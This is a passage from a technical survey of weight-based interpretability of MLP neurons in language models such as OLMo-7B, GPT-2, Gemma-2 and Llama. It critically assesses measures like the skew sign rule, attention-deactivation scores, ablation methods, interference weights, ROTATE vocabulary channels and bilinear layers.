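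Prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B occur mostly in the final layers. Partition neurons do too, but less consistently. This matches the findings from GPT-2 and Pythia, although OLMo-7B is a larger, gated model.

### The missing sign in gated neurons

The distinction between prediction and suppression is much less reliable in gated models, because a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's function unchanged but reverses the skew, so the skew cannot distinguish a prediction neuron from a suppression neuron.

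Gerstner and Schütze multiplied the skew by cos(w_gate, w_in), whose sign flips in the same reversal. They counted a neuron as a prediction neuron when the product was positive, a rule they call "not very trustworthy". The reasoning is that a neuron acts strongly only when its gate product is positive, and if w_in resembles w_gate, the input product is then probably positive too.

Geometry shows how weak it is. If stream vectors pointed in all directions equally often, the input product would be positive on a share 1 − θ/180° of the tokens with an open gate, where θ is the angle between w_gate and w_in. When the cosine is negative, the same calculation gives the share of negative input products if θ is the angle between w_gate and −w_in. The table applies the rule to the six example neurons from OLMo-7B and compares it with their strongest activations in 20 million tokens:

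| Neuron | cos(w_gate, w_in) | Share of open-gate tokens with the expected sign | Label from the rule | Effect at the strongest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | 0.529 | 68% | prediction | promotes "review" |
| "well" | 0.476 | 66% | prediction | promotes "well" |
| "again" | −0.716 | 75% | prediction | suppresses "again" |
| "these" | 0.499 | 67% | prediction | promotes "these" |
| "when" | −0.454 | 65% | prediction | promotes "when" |
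| "there" | −0.027 | 51% | suppression | promotes "there" |

The rule is wrong for two of the six. Gerstner and Schütze chose the "there" neuron as the clearest suppression neuron, but at its strongest activation, just after the words "here or", it predicts "there". Its gate and input weights are almost perpendicular, so the sign of their cosine carries almost no information. Most gated neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and input weights, so the division into 1,319 and 410 is doubtful. The total of 1,729 neurons with a narrow output doesn't depend on the rule.

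### Neurons that switch off attention heads

A neuron can influence more than token scores, and the same kind of calculation works for any later component that reads the stream through a fixed matrix, such as an attention head. A head multiplies the current token's stream vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, takes the query's dot product with the key of every earlier token, and turns the results into attention shares with a softmax. A neuron that adds w_out to the stream changes the query by W_Q w_out.

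Gurnee and colleagues were interested in the start-of-text token, because a head that attends only to it is in effect switched off. With w_out scaled to length 1 and k_start as the start-of-text token's key, their score for a neuron and a head is

h = (W_Q w_out) · k_start

If h is positive, the neuron should draw the head's attention to the start of the text and so weaken the head's output. These are called attention-deactivation neurons, and those with a strongly negative h are called attention-activation neurons.

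The softmax makes a neuron's effect on attention depend on context. Suppose a neuron raises the start token's attention score by 2. In a head that gave the start token half its attention, the share left for all other tokens falls from 50% to 12%. In a head that already gave it 99%, that share falls from 1% to 0.1%, which hardly matters. The score h also doesn't account for the other keys, so a neuron that raised every token's attention score by the same amount could have a high h without changing where the head attends.

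Gurnee and colleagues tested the prediction by path ablation, which deletes a neuron's contribution from the input of one head only. They did this at randomly chosen tokens in the second half of each text, since heads may behave unusually when there is little text to attend to. Of the neurons in layer 4, neuron 3594 had the highest score for head 0 of layer 5. Where the neuron was active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to the start token and increased the norm of the head's output, as predicted.

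They give five more neuron-head pairs, three of which involve the same head. GPT2-medium has 384 heads and 98,304 neurons, so six pairs show that such neurons exist but not how reliable the score is. A fuller test would compare scores with measured effects for a random sample of pairs.

In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze also scaled W_Qᵀ k_start to length 1, which makes the score a cosine, and required its absolute value to exceed 0.71. For random directions, that threshold is 45 standard deviations from zero. Many of the neurons that passed were already classed as partition neurons, which left four with no other role. All four were labelled deactivating, but that label comes from the same sign rule that failed for "there".

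### Early layers and indirect effects

The projection W_U w_out leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers and the final normalisation. In early layers, these indirect effects can matter more than the direct one.

Early neurons may not write in terms of the next token. When projected through the unembedding, the output weight of the "Egypt" neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". When Gerstner and Schütze used the input embeddings instead, all three of the neuron's weight vectors matched "Egypt". The neuron therefore seems to represent the current token, and "ian" looks like a side effect or a minor part of its function. The country names for the "Vietnam", "Thailand" and "Italy" neurons also came from the input embeddings, so early neurons are worth comparing with both matrices.

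GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so this ambiguity is easy to overlook. Geva and colleagues found readable themes in every layer and concluded that neurons throughout the network promote concepts. For an early neuron, however, a list of drinks might instead mean that the current token is a drink, and annotating the list cannot show which reading is correct.

Kurtosis also tends to be higher in the later layers. Avrahamy and colleagues tracked median kurtosis while OLMo-2-7B was trained on 4 trillion tokens. It started near zero and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle layers (around 15 to 20) and the last ones. Some of this rise could come from changes in the unembedding, because training clusters related token vectors. Those changes cannot explain the differences between layers, since every layer's neurons are compared with the same unembedding.

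### How well token lists describe a neuron

The most favourable recent evidence concerns neurons whose top tokens clearly share one concept. Avrahamy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, who found such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B and showed that disabling them made the models worse at producing knowledge about the concept. These neurons are a select group, so the result provides little evidence about neurons whose token lists look like noise.

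For ordinary neurons, token lists seem to work better as a supplement to activation data. Avrahamy and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues obtained better descriptions by combining activating texts with vocabulary projections than by using either alone. Avrahamy and colleagues' own comparison, on 20 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, was less clear. A language model wrote descriptions from 20 activating texts, with or without the top tokens of the gate and input weights, and another model judged which description better explained a given activation. For positive activations, descriptions that used the tokens won 67.5% of their comparisons, against 57.5% for those from texts alone. For negative activations, they won less often, 47.1% against 61.8%. The versions with tokens also described positive and negative activations separately, so the tokens may not have caused either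 difference.

Avrahamy and colleagues also tested how well the raw projection describes when a neuron activates. For each of 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, they took the gate weight's 50 top tokens as one candidate function, removed them, took the next 50, and so on. A language model described each list and wrote texts that should activate the neuron. A description passed if its texts activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did. 10% of the descriptions passed, compared with about 20% of descriptions borrowed at random. In a second test, a judge tried to pick the neuron's own description out of five and succeeded in 4% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

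Scores below chance suggest that the descriptions were misleading, not just vague. But the procedure gives every list equal weight, and most of the lists come from further down the ranking, where a token's position may mean very little. The result is so far stronger evidence against interpreting tokens deep in a ranking than against interpreting the first few. It also concerns gate weights, which the model never multiplies by the unembedding, whereas output weights at least have a direct path to the token scores.

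## Testing weight-based predictions against activations and interventions

A static reading is most reliable when the inputs can change the size of a neuron's effect but rarely its sign. The input-output cosine of an ungated neuron nearly meets this condition. Oh and colleagues found that the sign calculated from the weights alone matched the token-averaged sign for 96–99% of neurons in their two larger sizes of ungated model.

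Predictions from output weights do less well. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of each neuron in their 405-million-parameter models at tokens where it was active. Only one in twelve neurons moved the token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two scores, and five in six of those neurons were in the last quarter of the layers. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream kept about three fifths of its expected size four layers later and a fifth twelve layers later. The list of tokens a neuron promotes therefore gives little information about the final scores when the neuron is far from the output.

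The direction of a gated neuron's effect depends on the signs of two products, w_gate · x and w_in · x, and the weights alone don't determine how often each sign occurs.

### Why a cosine is not a correlation

Let m be the average of the normalised stream vectors at a layer, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which describes how much the stream varies in each direction. Over many tokens, the two products average w_gate · m and w_in · m, and their correlation is

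w_gateᵀ Σ w_in / √((w_gateᵀ Σ w_gate) × (w_inᵀ Σ w_in))

If the stream varies equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels from the formula, leaving cos(w_gate, w_in). Otherwise, directions in which the stream varies more contribute more to the correlation. Two similar reading vectors can therefore have negatively correlated dot products with the stream if their components have opposite signs along a direction of large variation.

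Even the correct correlation doesn't determine which signs the two products usually have, because it measures only how they vary together around their averages. If w_gate · m is far above zero and w_in · m is far below it, the products usually have opposite signs even when they rise and fall together.

For example, take w_gate = (0.92, 0.39) and w_in = (0.92, −0.39), which have a cosine of 0.70. They agree on the first coordinate and disagree on the second. The table assumes that the two coordinates vary independently and follow bell curves:

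| Average input | Standard deviations | Correlation of the products | Tokens on which they share a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0.70 | 75% |
| (0, 0) | 1 and 5 | −0.63 | 28% |
| (0, 5) | 1 and 1 | 0.70 | 5% |

The third row is more troubling because the correlation equals the cosine exactly, yet the signs disagree on 95% of tokens. Smaller shifts have a similar effect. The median neuron in Phi-2, an ungated model, has a positive pre-activation on 7.6% of tokens. If those pre-activations are normally distributed, their average is about 1.4 standard deviations below zero. If one product in the example averaged that far below zero and the other that far above, they would share a sign on about 15% of tokens.

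One pass over a corpus would give m and Σ for every layer, and from these the averages and correlation for every neuron. In OLMo-7B, Σ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for each layer, which is manageable. The method would no longer use the weights alone, and its results would depend on the corpus.

### Recording the four sign combinations

For GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts from Dolma, the model's training corpus, cutting each text off at 1,024 tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each of the four combinations of gate and input sign occurred.

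For each combination, they also stored the average and the 16 most extreme values of four quantities: the gate product, its value after Swish, the input product and the final activation. Each extreme value links to the text it came from. A text can appear only once in each list, so one repetitive document can't fill the list.

Adding the counts for the two combinations with a positive gate product gives the share of tokens on which the gate is open. The stored averages, weighted by the counts, give the overall average of each product but not the correlation between the two. The dataset can therefore show whether a shifted average pushes the products to opposite signs, but not whether one product also tends to fall when the other rises.

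### The "again" neuron in full

Neuron 9634 in the final layer of OLMo-7B is the depletion neuron for "again". In the 2026 description, w_out points towards "again", while w_gate and w_in both point away from it, and the cosine similarity between them is about 0.72. Gerstner and Schütze therefore expected the input's dot products with w_gate and w_in to share a sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive.

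The gate product was positive and the input product negative in 67.7% of cases, and both were negative in 17.34%. In the remaining 15%, the input product was positive and the gate product could have either sign. The two products therefore had the same sign in 17% to 32% of cases, compared with the 75% that the angle between the gate and input weight vectors alone would suggest.

In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze described the same neuron with the signs of w_in and w_out reversed, which is why they reported that it often activates positively. The table lists each combination under both conventions:

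| Gate product | Input product, 2025 signs | Input product, 2026 signs | Share of cases | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | before "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| positive | negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | raises it | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | negative | 17.34% | raises it | where "again" is a plausible next word |
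| negative | negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | lowers it | no clear pattern |

In the most common case, the neuron lowers the score of "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this keeps the model from predicting "again" where a similar adverb such as "meanwhile" belongs. In the second row, the strongest example is the word "door" before "often", which has no obvious connection with "again". They suggest that because the stream represents more concepts than it has dimensions, it sometimes points away from "again" for unrelated reasons, and that the neuron corrects this. They did not test either explanation.

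The clearest pattern is in the third row. Many of its strongest examples occur on words like "once", as in "once again", where "again" already ranks high among the model's predictions. The gate product is slightly negative there, so the dip in Swish reverses the neuron's usual effect and the neuron adds more of the "again" direction. A ReLU gate would output zero in these cases.

The strongest of these activations is only 1.58, but Swish never falls below about −0.28, so reaching that value requires an input product of −5.7 or lower. In the strongest examples, the residual stream must therefore point clearly towards "again" along w_in, while the gate product stays close enough to zero for Swish to be noticeably negative.

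This pattern describes only the extremes of the third combination. Its 17.34% share is about 3.5 million of the 20 million tokens, and "again" can be a plausible next word at only a small fraction of them. The neuron's contribution at the others is unknown.

The weights correctly predicted part of the behaviour. The input-output cosine of −0.85 implies that when the gate is open, the neuron's output opposes whatever w_in reads, and both rows with a positive gate product fit this. The prediction of how often each sign occurs was wrong. The input product is negative in 85% of cases, so a shifted average probably explains much of the failure.

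Negative values matter in other neurons too. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) examines "Wasserstein neurons", whose output distributions are far from a bell curve. Setting only the negative pre-activations of a small set of these neurons to zero impaired the models' grammar, while control interventions did not. The experiment supports taking negative values into account, but it doesn't test any weight-based measure, because the neurons were selected by their activations.

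### How the six case studies were chosen

The "again" neuron is one of six that illustrate the input-output classes. Gerstner and Schütze chose the six from prediction and suppression neurons only. For five of the classes they took the neuron with the highest kurtosis, and for orthogonal output they took the clearest suppression neuron. All six are in the last four of the model's 32 layers.

This left very few candidates in the largest classes:

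| Class | Typical neurons | Prediction or suppression neurons among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Conditional enrichment | 121,673 | 48 | 0.04% |
| Depletion | 243 | 73 | 30% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,439 | 69 | 0.6% |
| Proportional change | 23,814 | 317 | 1.3% |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 1,029 | 0.5% |

The "well" neuron illustrates a class of more than 120,000 neurons that dominates the early-middle layers, but it comes from layer 28 and a shortlist of 48. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that readers could call this cherry-picking and that the interpretations may not carry over to earlier layers or to neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

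The case studies show that a weight-based reading can be right, but not how often such readings are right. Even with a random sample, six successes out of six would only show, with 95% confidence, that readings succeed more than about 61% of the time. And not all the readings succeeded, since the expected sign was wrong for "again" and "there".

Gerstner and Schütze also describe about 40 other neurons, which they noticed for "not very systematic reasons". The results for these are more mixed. In neuron 5372 of layer 30, w_gate points towards "institute", while w_in and w_out point away from it. When the stream favours "institute", the gate opens and the input product is negative, so the neuron promotes "Institute" by subtracting w_out. It activates on "Massachusetts", where "Institute" is a plausible next word because of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

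Other neurons in this group match their weight-based predictions less well. All three weight vectors of neuron 10424 in the final layer relate to "score", but the neuron activates on "Paris". The vectors of neuron 3143 in layer 30 relate to authorities and uncertain reports, but it activates on "Philippines". Gerstner and Schütze could not explain either case. To estimate how often such predictions succeed, researchers would have to draw neurons at random from each class and layer and write down their predictions before looking at any activations.

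### What ablation adds and how it can mislead

Activations show when a neuron responds, and ablation tests whether the model depends on it. The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the activation. If an activation averages 2 and varies by only 0.1, setting it to zero removes a large constant that later layers may rely on, while setting it to its average changes almost nothing. Setting it to zero could therefore make the neuron seem important for processing particular words when it only supplies a constant.

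Ablating neurons one at a time can also make each seem less important than it is, because other neurons may have the same effect. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and two duplicate neurons each raise the correct token's score by 3, for a total lead of 6. Removing either neuron raises the loss by only 0.05, because a lead of 3 is still enough for a confident prediction. Removing both raises it by 0.69.

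Later layers can compensate as well. *Closed Gates Leak* reports an experiment that removed one layer's contribution from the input of the next layer's MLP. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, that MLP's output along the direction of the removed contribution then rose by about 34% of the contribution's size, averaged over the layers studied. The output rose because the MLP had been cancelling part of the contribution and stopped once it was removed, not because a backup mechanism took over. The MLP partly cancelled contributions taken from other tokens at least as strongly, so the effect wasn't specific to any particular information.

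The strength of an ablation can also change the result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes a joint ablation of two neurons, in layers 28 and 33 of Gemma-2-9b-it, that are central to the model's true-or-false verdicts. At each of four strengths, it scores how far other units support or oppose the verdict. One layer-27 neuron that detects "false" started at about −2.9. Its score was −0.5 at the lowest strength, about 3 at the next, and above 4 at the highest. The neuron comes before both ablated neurons, so its activation on the same text can't have changed, and the change in score must come from how later layers respond to its output.

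If an intervention damages a finished model, that doesn't show that training had to arrange the weights that way. When Oh and colleagues moved output weights to different neurons during training, the loss rose at first, but 90% of the increase disappeared before the output weights had recovered halfway. In three of the four runs, the loss recovered completely, while the output weights settled at a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to those in the undisturbed run.

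### Ablating neurons chosen by their weights

Few experiments ablate neurons selected by a static measure. The tests of context copying described earlier did so for entropy neurons, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* did so for neurons that feed GPT-2's induction heads.

The score measures how strongly a neuron's output weight feeds the query, key and value calculations of five induction heads. A behavioural test identified the heads, so only the ranking of neurons was based purely on weights. The experiment replaced the activations of each group of top-ranked neurons with their averages, then compared the damage with that from doing the same to five random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer.

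The top 1,000 neurons, or 2.7% of the total, accounted for 19.5% of the model's benefit from repeated text, while no random group accounted for more than 0.9%. Selecting neurons by their weights therefore found a group that matters for this behaviour. The intervention also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, so these neurons serve other purposes too. The random groups were matched only for size and layer, so some of the difference could arise because the selected neurons have larger norms or activate more often.

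If all 1,000 neurons contributed equally and their effects added up, the top 100 would have accounted for about 2% of the benefit, and a good ranking should give them more than an equal share. They accounted for less than 1%. Either the ranking is poor among the highest-scoring neurons, or the remaining neurons can make up for the loss of a small group, as in the example with duplicates. Ablating the second, third and later hundreds separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

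*Closed Gates Leak* uses interventions to test its claim that closed gates cause most of the damping in gated models. Removing the negative part of the nonlinearity from every MLP nearly eliminated the damping but also broke the models. Removing a similar amount of output from open gates broke them too, so the damage is not evidence about closed gates in particular.

Two gentler experiments worked better. One set small gate activations to zero, which lowered the damping to 74–89% of its original value and raised the loss by 0.06–0.35 nats. As a control, the researchers randomly zeroed enough open-gate outputs to raise the loss by the same amount, and the damping stayed at 98–102%. This rules out the objection that any harmful change would reduce damping.

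The other experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens while gradually removing the negative part of the nonlinearity. The damping of the previous layer's contribution fell to about zero, compared with 0.32 in a model trained on the same text without the change. The loss was 2.89, compared with 2.72 in the unchanged model, and three runs with different batch orders agreed closely. This is strong evidence that closed gates cause the damping in this model. But the change affected neurons of every weight class, so the experiment doesn't show what any one class contributes.

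The most relevant work on the classes themselves is *Weakening neurons*, the 2026 version of the six-class survey. *Closed Gates Leak* cites it for the finding that weakening neurons, whose output weights point against their input weights, have a strong effect when their gate products are negative. If so, describing these neurons only by what they do with open gates would leave out an important part of their function, as it does for the "again" neuron. Attributing such an effect to the weight class would require an ablation that compares weakening neurons with others from the same layer that have similar norms and gate frequencies.

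## Neurons that serve several features, and weight analysis with other units

The measures described so far give one number, class or list of tokens for a whole neuron, which works if the neuron has a single function. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the text, such as "the current word names a country", that the model represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream or in a layer's activations.

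### Why neurons share features

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons. A stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Among 100,000 random directions in such a stream, the most closely aligned pair would have a cosine of only about 0.1.

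The small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. If 100 random features are present with strength 1, a neuron that reads some other feature picks up noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. With 1,000 features present, the standard deviation reaches 0.49, and the noise is hard to distinguish from a real signal. Superposition therefore works only if each text contains few of the features the model can represent.

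Neurons can share features in a similar way. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each feature by activating two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron helps represent three. A later neuron can detect the feature assigned to neurons 1 and 2 by computing ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are their activations. The result is 1 when both are active and 0 when only one is. But if the feature for neurons 1 and 3 occurs together with the feature for neurons 2 and 4, all four neurons are active and all six features seem to be present.

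Anyone who studied neuron 1 alone would find that it responds to three unrelated things. Its output weight would have to serve all three, and deleting the neuron would remove all three features. Avrahamy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit that found combinatorial codes in small trained networks.

A neuron can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, two features can lie along diagonal directions in the activation space of two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features.

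### A cosine of zero that hides two effects

Take a ReLU neuron with no bias, w_in = (1, 1)/√2 and w_out = (1, −1)/√2. The cosine between the two vectors is 0, so the neuron seems to write something unrelated to what it reads. Suppose that feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the neuron has these effects:

| Features present | Stream before | Neuron adds | Stream after |
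|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A and B | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

The neuron strengthens A and weakens B. When both are present, it doubles A and erases B. The cosine misses this because it is a sum over features. If the features f₁, f₂ and so on are perpendicular unit vectors that span the stream, then

w_in · w_out = (w_in · f₁)(w_out · f₁) + (w_in · f₂)(w_out · f₂) + …

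Feature A contributes 0.5 to this sum and feature B contributes −0.5. A neuron that reads only A and writes only B also has a cosine of 0, but both of its terms are zero.

Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the features. If the features lay along (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the neuron in the table would read one and write the other. The same problem affects the large class of orthogonal output neurons in OLMo-7B. Some may write features unrelated to their input, while others may strengthen some features and weaken others by similar amounts. Even a neuron with a cosine of 0.6 can weaken a few features.

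### Weights that connect things by accident

Superposition also creates misleading connections between units. When two sets of features pass through a stream with fewer dimensions than features, almost every feature in one set overlaps somewhat with almost every feature in the other. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these misleading connections interference weights.

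The pentagon of five features in two dimensions, discussed with firing thresholds above, gives a concrete case. The network only has to copy each feature to its own output, so the only useful weights are those from each feature to itself. The geometry forces others:

| Connection | Weight |
|---|---|
| A feature to itself | 1.45 |
| A feature to either neighbour | 0.45 |
| A feature to either of the other two | −1.17 |

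The weight of −1.17 is nearly as large as the useful one, but it has no effect when a single feature is present, because ReLU already outputs zero for the absent feature. If two features that are not neighbours occur together, the same weight cancels both. Its effect therefore depends on which features occur together, and the weights don't contain that information.

Olah and colleagues trained a network to compress 100 features, each present 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and recover them. They multiplied the network's matrices to get the effective weight from every feature to every other. These products are called virtual weights because the model never stores them. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

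In this network, the useful weights were mostly the large ones. A harder version compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and had to compute a more complicated function than copying. In that version, useful and other weights overlapped in size, as they seem to do in real language models, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues discuss other ways to identify useful weights, such as their average effect or how often they have any effect, but these require running inputs through the network. The note is informal, and they ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

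A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection involves only the embedding and the unembedding, so the example doesn't depend on how the MLP is divided up.

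The study replaced the MLP's neurons with the features of a transcoder, a wider substitute layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with few units active at a time. This gave about 331 million virtual weights. Two measurements then separated useful weights from interference. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were helpful.

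Large weights can also cancel one another. One transcoder feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two add up to a nearly constant value. Looking only at the largest weights would wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

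These measurements require data as well as weights. Estimating effectiveness used about 537 million tokens, more than five times as many as the model was trained on. The results concern transcoder features, so the percentages may not hold for neurons. But the dot product of a neuron's output weight with a token's vector, or with a later neuron's input weight, is the same kind of virtual weight. Interference could be one reason why removing the 100 neurons that, judging by their weights, feed GPT-2's induction heads most strongly had so little effect.

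### Splitting one neuron's weights

Mixing several functions in one neuron affects the distribution of its token scores. If a neuron raises 1% of the vocabulary equally and doesn't affect the rest, the excess kurtosis of its scores is 95. With two separate groups of that size, the excess kurtosis is 45, and with ten it is 5. Searching for nearby directions with higher kurtosis might therefore recover the separate groups.

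Avrahamy and colleagues built a method called ROTATE on this idea. Given a weight vector w, it looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores)

The first two terms keep v close to w, and the last rewards token scores concentrated on a few tokens. The constant λ sets the balance. The resulting vectors are called vocabulary channels, and the method finds them one at a time:

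1. Choose a random vector h and reflect w in the plane perpendicular to it, which gives v = w − 2(w · h)h/‖h‖².

2. Adjust h by gradient descent until the loss stops falling, or for at most 3,000 steps.

3. Save v as a channel. Exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores from later kurtosis calculations, so that the search doesn't find the same channel again.

4. Start again with a new random h. The experiments used 50 rounds for each weight vector.

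Despite the name, step 1 uses a reflection. A reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so only the cosine term ties a channel to its neuron. In a test on 50 neurons, 20 rounds accounted for 78% of the length of the gate weight with the exclusion in step 3, and 19% without it.

The decomposition uses only the weight vector and the unembedding. It takes hours of GPU time per layer, far longer than computing cosines. The results are fairly stable. When Avrahamy and colleagues repeated the search from different random starts, matching channels had an average cosine of 0.9.

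Splitting the weights of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B into channels separates two functions that a single list of top tokens would mix. The neuron activates positively on text about positive and negative quantities, including comparisons in program code, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One channel of its gate weight favours "negative" and another favours "until". The output weight also has channels for both subjects. A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", and a negative one promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". Predicting which function applies still requires the sign of the input product, which Avrahamy and colleagues took from real text.

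### Do the channels match what the neuron does?

The two tests, the same ones on which the raw token lists scored below chance, covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel of a gate weight from the channel's top 50 tokens and some activating texts. The first test checked whether new texts that fitted the description activated the neuron.

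The second test measured coverage. For a text that strongly activated the neuron, the researchers found the channel most aligned with the stream at that point, and a judge model tried to pick that channel's description out of five.

The comparison method used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few learned features. For each neuron, it took the 15 features most similar to the gate weight.

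| Test | ROTATE channels | Autoencoder features | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description predicts activation | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| Judge picks the right description | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

ROTATE did better in every layer tested. The coverage test favours it somewhat, because 50 channels offer more chances of a good match than 15 features. The method is "data-free" only in how it finds the channels, since the descriptions relied on activating texts. But those texts alone can't explain the results, because the descriptions of the raw token lists relied on them too.

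The channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's own projection, close to that of randomly chosen tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens the raw list misses. It could also mean that the search finds concepts that have little to do with the neuron. The gap between a neuron's own channels and the random baseline is evidence against this second explanation for many channels, but even in the best layer 29% failed the first test.

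Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels from the weights. Removing the channel most aligned with an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing other channels hardly changed it. Arithmetic partly explains the drop, because removing a unit vector v from the weight vector w lowers its product with the stream vector x by (w · v)(v · x), and they had picked the channel with the largest v · x. The lack of effect from other channels is more informative because it shows that different inputs drive the neuron through different channels.

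For output weights, they inserted the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, then examined its output. Removing a channel cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87–90%, and removing a different channel raised it by 14–24% on average. They had to multiply the output weights by factors as large as 400 to get readable output, so the experiment tests what information the vector contains but gives little evidence about the neuron's effect at its normal strength.

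### Descriptions from channels and from activations

The most practical comparison tested descriptions of whole neurons. For each of 150 random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Avrahamy and colleagues took 25 channels from the gate weights and 25 from the input weights. They had a language model combine the channel descriptions, separately for positive and negative activations. They compared the results with an existing set of descriptions based on activations alone, and with the combination of activating texts and raw top tokens described earlier. A judge model again chose the better explanation of each activation.

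ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons against the descriptions from activations alone on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation. It performed about as well as the combined descriptions on the 100 texts with the strongest activations, and better than them on lower-ranked texts. This is plausible because a description written from a neuron's strongest activations may miss whatever causes its moderate ones.

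The judge may also have favoured broad descriptions. In one comparison that ROTATE won, the text was C++ code for reading a host name. The winning description mentioned sleep, dreaming, returning, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays, while the losing one was mostly about sleep. A longer list is more likely to contain something that fits a given text. A fairer test would also include texts that do not activate the neuron and penalise descriptions that fit them.

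The method finds only directions that correspond to tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss functions such as tracking position or regulating confidence (the role of entropy neurons).

### Layers that can be read exactly

Another way around the problem is to change the model. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied gated layers without the nonlinearity. A neuron in such a layer adds

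(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

to the stream. Without a Swish to bend the gate product, the whole layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. Choose an output direction u, such as the unembedding vector of a token. The amount that the layer writes along u is xᵀQx, where

Q = sum over neurons of (u · w_out) × ½(w_gate w_inᵀ + w_in w_gateᵀ)

The entry of Q in row i and column j determines how the product of stream coordinates i and j affects the output along u. Stacking one such matrix for every output coordinate gives a third-order tensor (an array with three indices) that describes the layer completely.

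Averaging the two orders of w_gate and w_in makes Q symmetric without changing xᵀQx. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, so

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each term depends on a single direction, so the terms don't interact. The formula used above for double checking is the same decomposition applied to a single neuron. It is approximate for a Swish gate but exact in a bilinear layer.

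The eigenvectors combine contributions from all the neurons, and the individual neurons become somewhat arbitrary. Suppose one neuron computes x₁² and another computes x₂², and both write along u. Replacing them with neurons that compute ½(x₁ + x₂)² and ½(x₁ − x₂)², and also write along u, leaves their total effect unchanged. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would describe the two layers differently, even though their tensors are identical.

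Pearce and colleagues tested the approach mainly on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. In a model that classified handwritten digits, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero, and the top eigenvectors looked like pieces of the digit, such as the horizontal stroke of a 5. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on single outlying pixels, which made overfitting visible in the weights.

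Pearce and colleagues also tried a public puzzle, in which a classifier answers "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. One large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the hidden picture. Squaring the image's dot product with the eigenvector gives a large value for both the picture and its negative, so one eigenvector is enough. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint. But the method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network, so they had to train a bilinear one for the same task.

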